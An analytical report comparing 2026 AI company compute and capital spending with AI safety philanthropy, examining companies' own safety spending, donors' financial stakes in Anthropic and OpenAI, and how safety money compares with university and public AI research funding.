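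Capital expenditure also overlaps with the AI companies' own costs. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, Google counts the purchase of the chips and Anthropic counts the rent, so adding the two counts the same machines twice. Regranting causes the same problem in totals for philanthropy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids double counting by assigning computing power to the developer that uses it, whoever owns it. The timing also differs, because a company pays for a chip up front and then uses it for several years.

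But capital expenditure understates how much a company spends on AI if it rents its computing power. Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its computing costs. That will change, since Anthropic now plans to buy some chips and install them in data centers that other companies operate.

Reports disagree about the size of Anthropic's future spending commitments. Almazora's headline figure in September was $518 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a higher one, and Tully adds up seven contracts to get $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says roughly $800 billion. The totals presumably cover different sets of contracts. They all span several years, so none is comparable to one year of grants.

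### Venture investment

Investors put about $200 billion into private AI companies in 2025, roughly half of all venture investment worldwide, according to the data firm Crunchbase. Most of this money pays for the costs already described, so adding it to capabilities spending would count most of it twice.

Companies can also hold the money they raise, so venture totals are a good measure of how much a company could spend if it had to, but a poor measure of what it spent last year. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

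### Three ratios

The table compares three versions of capabilities spending in 2026 with the $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion that safety donors will probably pay out.

| Capabilities spending | Amount in 2026 | Multiple of safety philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing | $10–20 billion | 7–22 |
| Research computing at five frontier companies | $43–143 billion | 30–160 |
| Capital expenditure | $700 billion–$1 trillion | 500–1,100 |

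The middle row involves the most guesswork. It includes $50 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, against about 1.7 million for OpenAI. If Google DeepMind's costs per chip match OpenAI's, they come to $29 billion to $74 billion. Epoch doubts that Meta had the most computing in 2025 and thinks SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was probably fifth. The figure used for the two together, $20 billion to $60 billion, is a guess. The total is $129 billion to $214 billion, and research again accounts for one-third to two-thirds of it. The row leaves out salaries, so the real research budgets are larger.

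The first ratio is useful for judging what outside researchers can do, because they compete with a company's research budget when they repeat its experiments to check its claims or try to hire people it also wants. The second is the best measure of how much effort the world puts into making AI more powerful, compared with making it safe. The third is the best indicator of how much money depends on AI's commercial success, and so of how much data center owners stand to lose from strict rules. It is a bad measure of research effort, but defenders of safety philanthropy have an obvious reason to quote it because it produces the most dramatic number.

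The first two rows still understate the gap, because they compare company research with everything donors pay for, including training courses and policy work. Technical research made up roughly a third of safety commitments in 2025. If that share holds in 2026, Anthropic's spending on research computing is 20 to 65 times what donors pay for technical safety research, and the corresponding multiple for all five companies is about 90 to 480.

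The gap between AI companies' spending and safety philanthropy has widened even though donors are giving much more. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on computing, about nine times the $46 million Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety. In 2026 Anthropic will spend about 30 times what Coefficient expects to commit. Coefficient's 2026 total also covers more than its 2023 figure did, so a like-for-like comparison would show the gap widening further. Over the last year donors have nearly kept up, with commitments roughly tripling while Anthropic's computing costs quadrupled and OpenAI's tripled.

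### What companies spend on safety themselves

These ratios wrongly treat all safety money as philanthropy, when companies also do safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a rare published figure for a company's own effort. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development computing between July 13 and July 20, 2026. Research that AI systems carried out took about 12 percent.

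If 6% of the $10 billion to $20 billion a year spent on research computing goes to safety, that is $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion, not counting salaries. This is close to what all safety donors will pay out for every purpose in 2026, and probably more than they will pay for technical research. Companies therefore probably fund most AI safety research.

One week is weak evidence for a whole year, since a few large experiments could raise or lower the figure. Anthropic also decided which work counted as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post behind the estimate, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor numbers like this one, which would help.

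Other companies may well spend a smaller share. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded company and had a reason to publish a number that supports this image. But research budgets are so large that if the five frontier companies spent an average of just 1 percent of their research computing on safety, the total would be $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion, about the same as philanthropy.

A prospectus gives a company the opposite incentive, because investors may worry that caution will cost them money. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company may be sincere both when it tells the public about its safety work and when it tells investors that it runs like a normal business, but neither account is a reliable measure of its spending.

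Staff numbers are even harder to compare, because one company may count only researchers who study future risks while another also counts everyone who filters harmful answers. They can also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that about 16 were left.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

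OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety spending in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike were to lead the work.

The promise was for 20 percent of the computing OpenAI had in 2023, though many people remember it as 20 percent of all OpenAI's computing. If OpenAI's computing tripled every year, the rate You estimates for its spending, then by 2026 it had 27 times as much, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.7 percent of the total. OpenAI could have kept the promise in full while devoting a steadily shrinking share of its computing to the problem.

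OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power for its research. *Fortune* reported soon afterward, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. This is a good reason to prefer reports of computing already used, like Anthropic's, over promises.

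### Joint funds

Companies also pay into shared funds for outside researchers, but the sums are tiny. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Part of that came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $10 million on computing in a little over two hours.

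The Alignment Project, a newer and somewhat bigger fund, is run by the UK AI Security Institute and has more than £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division among its backers. Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic funders also contribute, and nobody has published how much each backer gives. These funds matter more than their size suggests, because a company can't direct the research they pay for as easily as it directs its own staff. They still make up a very small part of what companies spend on safety.

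### Does making a model obedient count as safety?

Any estimate of how much companies spend on safety depends on whether it includes research that also improves products, such as work to make a model follow instructions, stop inventing facts and leave customers' files alone.

The case for counting this work as safety is that getting an AI system to do what people intend is the central problem of alignment, whether or not solving it is profitable. It is good if companies can earn money by making their models trustworthy. A strict definition that excluded everything useful would also exclude some of the best safety research just because that research worked.

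Critics reply that a company would do most of this work even if nobody worried about a catastrophe. They add that good behavior in ordinary use may be weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave when it could gain by disobeying. The work also brings in money for the next, more powerful model, so in their view a company that labels its product development "safety" is taking credit for spending that may increase the danger.

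Recent proposals to slow AI development by limiting capabilities work have had to define how it differs from safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts computing as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing budget for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research, and 4 percent to run classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse. If the other research counts as safety spending, counting the classifiers too would double the total from 4 to 8 percent.

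In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest rule would classify everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer to exempt narrow safety research, so that companies under a limit on capabilities work can still do it. In unclear cases, they would rather label harmless work as capabilities than exempt real capabilities work, because companies might relabel their projects to escape the limit.

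Deliberately erring in that direction is sensible for a regulator, but it is wrong for measuring spending because it makes company safety spending look smaller than it is. For comparison with philanthropy, a better test is to count work as safety spending only if a company that cared solely about profit wouldn't do it. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would mostly count, at least where the law doesn't require it, but teaching a model to follow a customer's formatting instructions would not. A great deal of alignment research falls in between, and Anthropic's 6 percent could be well above or below what this test would give.

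## Where does the safety money come from, and how far does it depend on AI companies?

About four-fifths of AI safety philanthropy in 2026 comes from funders with a past or present stake in a company that builds frontier AI, either through their own shares or through those of their donors. The companies don't choose the grants, but much of the donors' wealth depends on AI's commercial success, and several donors helped get Anthropic started.

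The four-fifths figure is the combined share of Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences. It is rough because Coefficient and Lightcone Commons also have donors with no known stake in AI companies.

### The fortunes behind the grants

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz's fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta, which trains frontier models. He also cofounded Asana, a software company that sells AI features it developed with help from Anthropic and OpenAI.

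Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board. He and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

The *Times* says only that the stake would be worth billions. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled page and a weak source, estimates it at 0.8 to 2.5 percent of Anthropic, or $12 billion to $37 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in Anthropic's November 2026 initial public offering (IPO). The true value is probably lower because Anthropic has issued many new shares since the early rounds. The same page says the couple moved only a $500 million portion of the stake, in November 2025, though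 their spokesman is a better source for the date. At Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, $500 million was about 0.8 percent of the company, so the "portion" may have been the whole stake.

Jaan Tallinn has invested in two frontier developers. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, approached him for money in early 2021, and credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, put his assets at €15.5 billion after Anthropic's IPO, up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier. If the whole increase came from Anthropic, at least a third of his wealth is now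 in its shares.

The OpenAI Foundation is the funder that depends most directly on a single company. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the foundation with a stake of about 26 percent in the company, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). If that round diluted every shareholder equally, the foundation now owns about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. It plans to commit more than $1 billion across all its programs within a year, or about half of 1 percent of the stake's value. Manifund notes that this goal counts approved grant agreements rather than cash paid.

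Some companies give directly. Nvidia committed $250 million of computing to British researchers, an average of $50 million a year, which is close to what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes annually. The gift also serves Nvidia's business by giving researchers a reason to build their tools around its chips. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September. Its awards can pay for the time of experts from Mercor's own platform, so some of that money may never leave the company.

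### When safety donors paid to build AI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The $10 million a year was roughly a third of OpenAI's 2017 spending. The grant was for general support, so it paid for making AI more capable as well as safer.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board, where he could argue for caution. He was then engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy disclosed this when it announced the grant. The Amodeis and five others went on to found Anthropic, which Karnofsky later joined.

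The grant's effect is hard to judge. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, after which Open Philanthropy's money can't have given the funder much influence. The *Times* reports that Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business. The grant came with no shares, so Open Philanthropy didn't profit from OpenAI's success. But the grant did help OpenAI grow while it was still small and developing its early language models.

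The investments in Anthropic were much larger. Tallinn led its first big funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, of which about $500 million came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's biggest donors, is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. FTX's investment was about as much as all philanthropists committed to AI safety in 2025.

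These investors wanted a frontier company that put safety first. Anthropic has done a great deal of safety research, so they got at least part of what they wanted, but it also became another large competitor in the race they were worried about. Its founders were well-known researchers and would probably have raised money elsewhere, but perhaps more slowly and from people who cared less about safety. Moskovitz told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

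### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven cofounders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. Each owns roughly 240 million shares, according to Kanchwala's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*, so the pledge covers about 1.34 billion.

The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge changes quickly. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the IPO price of $83, the pledge was worth $112 billion. In early December the shares closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), which put the pledge at about $161 billion. Its value had doubled in under six weeks, though the founders had promised nothing new.

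The founders could also change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed recipients or dates. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the IPO, although some may become available after about six months. However, *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that they planned to sell $1.75 billion of stock in the offering itself. Eighty percent of that would be $1.4 billion before tax, about as much as philanthropists are committing to AI safety in all of 2026.

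The employees' promises are smaller but firmer. About half the staff pledge shares to charity through a matching program. Anthropic gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match will add $53 billion, at $95 a share. Other shareholders pay for the match, as Weinberg describes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to a charity.

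Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, worth about $101 billion at the December price. Its board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the value rises 50 percent above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. The price reached $123.18 on December 3.

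None of these promises is specifically for AI safety. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that charities helping poor households and wild animals are also preparing for the money. The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic, so any safety research it paid for would be closer to the company's safety spending than to independent philanthropy.

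### Attempts at separation

The couple transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, so they can't personally profit from any gains. The transfer doesn't show who controls the shares now or what the proceeds will fund. If the nonprofit funds AI safety, or causes the couple would otherwise have funded, a rise in Anthropic's value still increases what they can do with their own money.

Coefficient's policy of giving away its shares in AI and biosecurity companies, announced in October 2026, has a similar gap. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets and was already a major grantee. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million for the charity, paid by Good Ventures. If valuable shares later allow Coefficient to give the charity less cash, Coefficient keeps the savings and so regains a financial interest in the companies. Coefficient could largely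 fix this by promising that the shares won't reduce its ordinary grants to the charity.

The policy still helps, because Coefficient's staff won't watch a company's share price while deciding whether to fund a campaign to regulate it, and they gain nothing themselves if the shares rise. But a funder that has backed a company may want it to succeed for reasons other than money, even after giving the shares away.

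The Astralis Foundation has the strictest funding rule. It refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funding. Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention outside investors, so someone who got rich on Anthropic shares without working there could apparently still give. The rule also shuts Astralis out of the fastest-growing source of money in the field.

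### How much could Anthropic money add?

Once donors are free to sell their Anthropic shares, they could plausibly add between $0.5 billion and $6 billion a year to AI safety funding. The table starts with about 2.14 billion pledged shares, with 1.34 billion from the founders and 0.8 billion from employees' pledges and the company's match. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund. The starting assumption is a 5 percent annual payout, roughly what US law requires of private foundations, although donor-advised funds don't have to meet that requirement. The 10 percent share for AI safety is a guess, and it is low compared with Coefficient, which put about a third of its 2025 giving into AI.

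| Assumptions | At $119.68 a share | At $83 | At half the December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and match only; 5% paid out yearly; 10% of that to AI safety | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Founders too; 5% paid out; 10% to AI safety | $1.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Founders too; 10% paid out; 25% to AI safety | $6.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.2 billion |

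The amount in the middle row would roughly double what safety donors are paying out in 2026. It is also a fairly cautious figure compared with a widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Pollard reports that she expects the rise of the leading US AI companies to add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. A tenth of that would be $3.7 billion.

Little of this money will arrive before the second half of 2027. Coefficient Giving is preparing for much larger growth in 2027 and 2028, and expects the AI boom to bring in new donors. But people often don't follow through on their intentions to give. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". The field is also short of people to choose grants, so money could arrive faster than anyone can spend it well.

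The value of the pledges also depends heavily on the share price. Anthropic's stock fell as low as $73.85 in late November and closed at $106.45 the following Monday, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). That rise increased the value of the founders' pledge by about $44 billion, which is more than 25 years of safety giving at the 2026 rate.

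A crash would also hurt existing donors. Suppose AI shares halve, the couple has between a quarter and three-quarters of its wealth in them, and it cuts its giving in proportion to its losses. Coefficient's $1 billion would then shrink by between $125 million and $375 million. Tallinn's giving and the OpenAI Foundation's would probably fall at the same time, so having several funders offers less protection than it seems. Grants already promised for several years would delay the cuts, and a crash might make researchers and chips cheaper.

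AI safety grantees lost money they had been promised when FTX failed in November 2022 and its charitable fund collapsed. In 2024, the bankruptcy estate sold FTX's Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

### Do the donors gain from the rules they pay for?

Critics see a conflict of interest when donors who own part of Anthropic pay for research and advocacy that warn of danger and call for regulation. Big companies can afford audits, licenses and lawyers more easily than new ones, so regulation may protect the leading companies. A limit on training more powerful models might even preserve the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic near the top.

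Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is large enough to make this motive possible. If it is worth €5.2 billion, a rule that raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent would earn him €52 million, more than the roughly $44 million he is giving in 2026 through the two main funds he supports.

But a rule that lowered Anthropic's value by 10 percent would cost him ten times as much, and he funds people who want rules that could have that effect. His stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. He has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for safety inspections between frontier companies. Defenders say someone trying to get rich from Anthropic wouldn't pay for any of this. Moskovitz has publicly said Anthropic should slow down, and he gave up the chance to profit from his shares.

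Defenders can also point out that Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so their stakes in the company can't explain why they started. Those stakes could still affect what they support now.

The details of the rules would be better evidence than the donors' statements. A fixed license fee is hardest on small companies, while a liability law costs the most for developers whose systems do the most damage, which will often be the biggest ones. The critics' case would be much stronger if the donors' grantees mostly backed rules that are hardest on small companies, or asked for exemptions that suited Anthropic. Tallinn's list includes liability laws but also data center certifications, which could favor companies that can afford the paperwork, so it isn't decisive evidence either way.

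Comparing the groups Coefficient funds with those Astralis funds would also help. If both sets of groups push for similar rules, the donors' shares in AI companies probably aren't the reason. Naming the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake would let outsiders check whether it pays for AI policy work.

Share prices could show whether talk of danger helps AI companies' owners, but Anthropic has traded publicly for only about two weeks. Its shares rebounded in late November during debate over proposals to slow AI, but technology stocks in general were also swinging sharply. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* provides a little evidence that alarm is bad for business. It reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow down unsettled some of the startups that buy from them.

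The critics' theory that donors are secretly trying to make money seems weak. A more plausible worry is that safety groups will go easy on Anthropic. Its employees have pledged $23 billion in shares, and many of them care about AI risk. An organization that hopes for some of that money has a reason to save its harshest criticism for OpenAI or Meta, even if nobody asks it to. Researchers could test this by checking whether groups that start taking money from Anthropic's staff become gentler toward the company than groups that refuse it, such as Astralis.

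## How does safety money compare with university and public funding of AI research?

Safety donors probably provide between 1 and 4 percent of the money for AI research at American universities. Governments and technology companies provide most of the rest, so a typical machine-learning professor has little to gain financially from warning about AI's dangers. Safety donors are the main funders only in a small subfield, most of which is outside universities.

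### Public research budgets

The US government budgeted about $4.2 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. This figure comes from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report on federal computing research. The total includes $2.4 billion for programs mainly about AI and $1.8 billion for the AI part of other programs, such as medical data analysis. The table shows the AI budgets of the largest agencies and of NIST, the standards agency, in millions of dollars.

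| Agency | 2025 budget | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,265 | 748 | −41% |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 560 | 449 | −20% |
| Pentagon, without DARPA | 531 | 394 | −26% |
| DARPA | 324 | 242 | −25% |
| NIST | 56 | 54 | −3% |
| All agencies | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

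The 2026 column shows what the Trump administration requested, not what the agencies received. Congress rejected the proposed cuts to NSF and NIH and kept both near their 2025 levels, according to George Mason University. NSF received $8.75 billion for all sciences, more than twice the request.

The administration has tried again to cut NSF's funding for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $3.96 billion in ordinary annual funding, 55 percent less than in 2025. AI funding would fall less than funding for most sciences, by 32 percent, from $965 million to $655 million. Across all fields, the number of new research grants would fall from 5,800 a year to 2,100, and the share of proposals funded from 18 percent to 7 percent.

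NSF's own AI total for 2025 is $75 million higher than the White House report's figure for NSF, and NSF warns that its total may overlap with other programs. The total is also 52 percent higher than the $636 million that an earlier NSF budget document, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives for 2024. The White House figures for NSF rose only 8 percent, so most of the apparent growth probably came from counting more programs as AI.

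By contrast, the administration wants to increase the budget of DARPA, the military research agency, from the $4.322 billion Congress gave it for 2026 to $5.039 billion for 2027. That money covers every kind of military technology, and a good part of it goes to companies, so the AI line in the table is a better guide to what a computer science department could hope to get.

European public funding is harder to add up because it comes from both the European Union and national governments. The European Commission has long aimed to spend €1 billion a year on AI through its research and digital programs, which also fund companies. In 2024, Britain's main public funder of engineering research committed £80 million to nine AI research hubs, or about £16 million a year over five years.

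### How much safety money reaches universities?

Safety philanthropy looks large next to these budgets. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, slightly more than NSF's AI budget for 2025. A critic could fairly say that one couple's foundation operates on the scale of a national science agency. But much of the foundation's money goes to independent research groups, training programs and policy work. Only the part that reaches university labs gives professors a direct reason to change what they study.

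Schmidt Sciences is the safety donor most focused on academics. Its first $10 million went to 27 projects, according to Manifund, or about $370,000 each. That is less than the average NSF research grant, which pays $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in total. Schmidt's call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems offers up to $1 million per project and at most $10 million in total. Google DeepMind is one of the call's five funders, so some of the academic safety money comes from a frontier company.

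Coefficient and Schmidt together committed $167 million to technical safety research in 2025. Coefficient doesn't publish the share that went to universities. If universities got 15 to 35 percent of the combined amount, which is a guess, they received $25 million to $60 million.

About three-quarters of NSF's 2025 funding went to colleges and universities. The same share of its AI budget would be about $730 million. If the other federal agencies passed on between a quarter and half of their AI money to universities, the government gave universities $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion for AI research. On these assumptions, safety donors supplied 1 to 4 percent of the combined total.

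Even if universities had received all of the $167 million, not just the guessed share, safety donors would have supplied only 7 to 10 percent. The calculation leaves out company gifts and universities' own money, which would lower the percentage, and smaller safety donors, who would raise it a little.

The percentage may not have risen much in 2026, even though Coefficient gave more, because its two largest known grants went to Resolution and Redwood Research, which are independent of any university.

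A large cut in federal funding would make safety donors more important even if their giving stayed the same. If universities lost a third of their federal AI money, the top of the range would rise from about 4 percent to a little over 5 percent. The effect on individual professors would be larger than this increase, because far more of them would have been turned down for NSF grants and be looking for another funder.

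### What companies pay professors

Companies are probably more important funders of AI professors than safety donors are, but there is no published total for corporate gifts to universities. Some of the money comes alongside public grants. Nvidia is contributing $77 million and NSF $75 million to a project to build open AI models for scientists. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI leads the project, so universities will get only part of the money. Capital One and Intel joined NSF in a $100 million round for five national AI research institutes and a central hub.

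The best-known study of company influence, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), counts people instead of dollars. It covers all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla used the professors' websites and CVs to check whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 they could classify, 77 (52 percent) had. When they also counted company-funded graduate study and past employment, including internships and consulting, 84 percent of those they could classify had some financial tie.

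Those percentages exclude 118 unclassified professors. If none of them had ever received a company grant, the true share would be 29 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 73 percent. The count also treats a small award from ten years ago the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that elite universities like these four aren't typical.

Of the 33 professors with known funding who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58 percent) had received money directly from companies. The share was the same for all AI professors, so the data don't suggest that companies were singling out ethicists. Of the 33 ethics researchers, 32 had some kind of tie to a company.

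Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will drift toward questions their funders like, even if nobody asks them to. The argument is reasonable and applies just as well to safety donors. Google has used it too, dismissing work by a group critical of the company because Oracle, which has an interest in hurting Google, paid for it.

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. Professors whose students mostly want company jobs have a reason to stay on good terms with companies, even if those companies don't fund their labs.

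Both studies are dated, since the faculty data end in April 2020 and the model data in 2021, before ChatGPT and before company research budgets grew to tens of billions of dollars. The newer evidence is less direct. NSF reports that more than 2,000 students a year do research at its joint industry-university centers, and that member companies hire about 30 percent of them when they finish. These centers cover many fields besides AI. NSF also proposes to cut its main graduate fellowship program from $433 million to $247 million and to ask companies to share the cost of new fellows. If that happens, more young scientists will depend on company money from the start of their careers.

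Companies also control access to their systems, which no grant can replace. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outside researchers probably need legal protection to study AI products already in use, and would otherwise have to rely on partnerships with companies. A professor who depends on such a partnership may hesitate to embarrass the company, and counts of grants don't show this dependence.

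### How many AI papers are about safety?

Until recently, only 2 percent of AI research worldwide was about safety, according to a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5 percent for the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, or about 8,600 papers, and 1 percent for Chinese research.

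The share has since grown quickly at the three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, according to a count in which a language model read every title and abstract.

It is hard to reconcile a count in which 5 percent of American AI papers are about safety with one in which the share at the top conferences is 0.3 percent. The most likely explanation is that Georgetown used a much broader definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the group had to write its own definition because the field has no widely accepted one. Work on making an image classifier reliable in bad weather could count as safety under a broad definition but not under one limited to harm from advanced AI. Some of the growth at conferences may also come from researchers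 describing familiar work in newly fashionable terms.

Most of the biggest producers of safety papers are universities with many sources of money besides safety donors. *AI safety*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists Carnegie Mellon first, with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452) and Stanford (445). American safety donors probably paid for very little of the Chinese work. Much safety research would therefore exist without them, at least under Georgetown's broad definition.

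The narrower conference count supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Safety's share of papers in 2026 is at least twice the donors' likely share of academic AI funding. If safety papers cost about as much as other papers, governments and companies must be paying for many of them. The comparison is rough because companies and nonprofits also publish at these conferences, and theoretical papers can cost very little.

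### Public money for safety

Governments now fund some safety research. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026 with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office for testing advanced AI. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the goal as AI that is more reliable in high-stakes settings, easier for operators to understand, and secure against adversaries. The current round offers university teams about $1.5 million for one year, nearly eight times what an average NSF grant pays annually. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* gives a wider range for projects, $750,000 to $3 million or more.

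The program's research agenda came from a report that its organizers wrote with eight frontier companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies. The customers want AI they can use, so a professor who wants this money has reason to emphasize that today's AI is unreliable, but not to call for a halt to its development.

NSF had earlier awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, in a program it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Some public funding for AI safety therefore includes philanthropic money, which could be counted twice if the public funding is added to the donors' totals. The $10.9 million covers several years of work but equaled less than 2 percent of NSF's AI budget for 2024 alone.

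NSF's general plans have also adopted some of the vocabulary of safety research. Its 2026 budget request listed "explainability and robustness" among the topics for basic AI research, and the 2027 request lists "interpretability, control and robustness". Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and control means keeping it from doing damage even if it tries to. Safety donors favor both topics. NSF doesn't publish how much it spends on them, and the new wording may not change its spending.

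CAISI is small. It is part of NIST, whose entire AI research budget was about $56 million in 2025, so CAISI probably spent less than that on research. The cuts proposed for 2026 would barely have reduced NIST's budget.

Britain acted earlier, giving the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, which comes from companies and philanthropists as well as the government. The computing Nvidia has promised British researchers is worth more each year than that whole fund.

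### Does alarm pay?

Most machine-learning professors have no strong financial reason to voice alarm about AI or to stay silent. Their universities pay their salaries, tenure protects that income, and government grants cover much of their research. A professor can win those grants for years without giving an opinion on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

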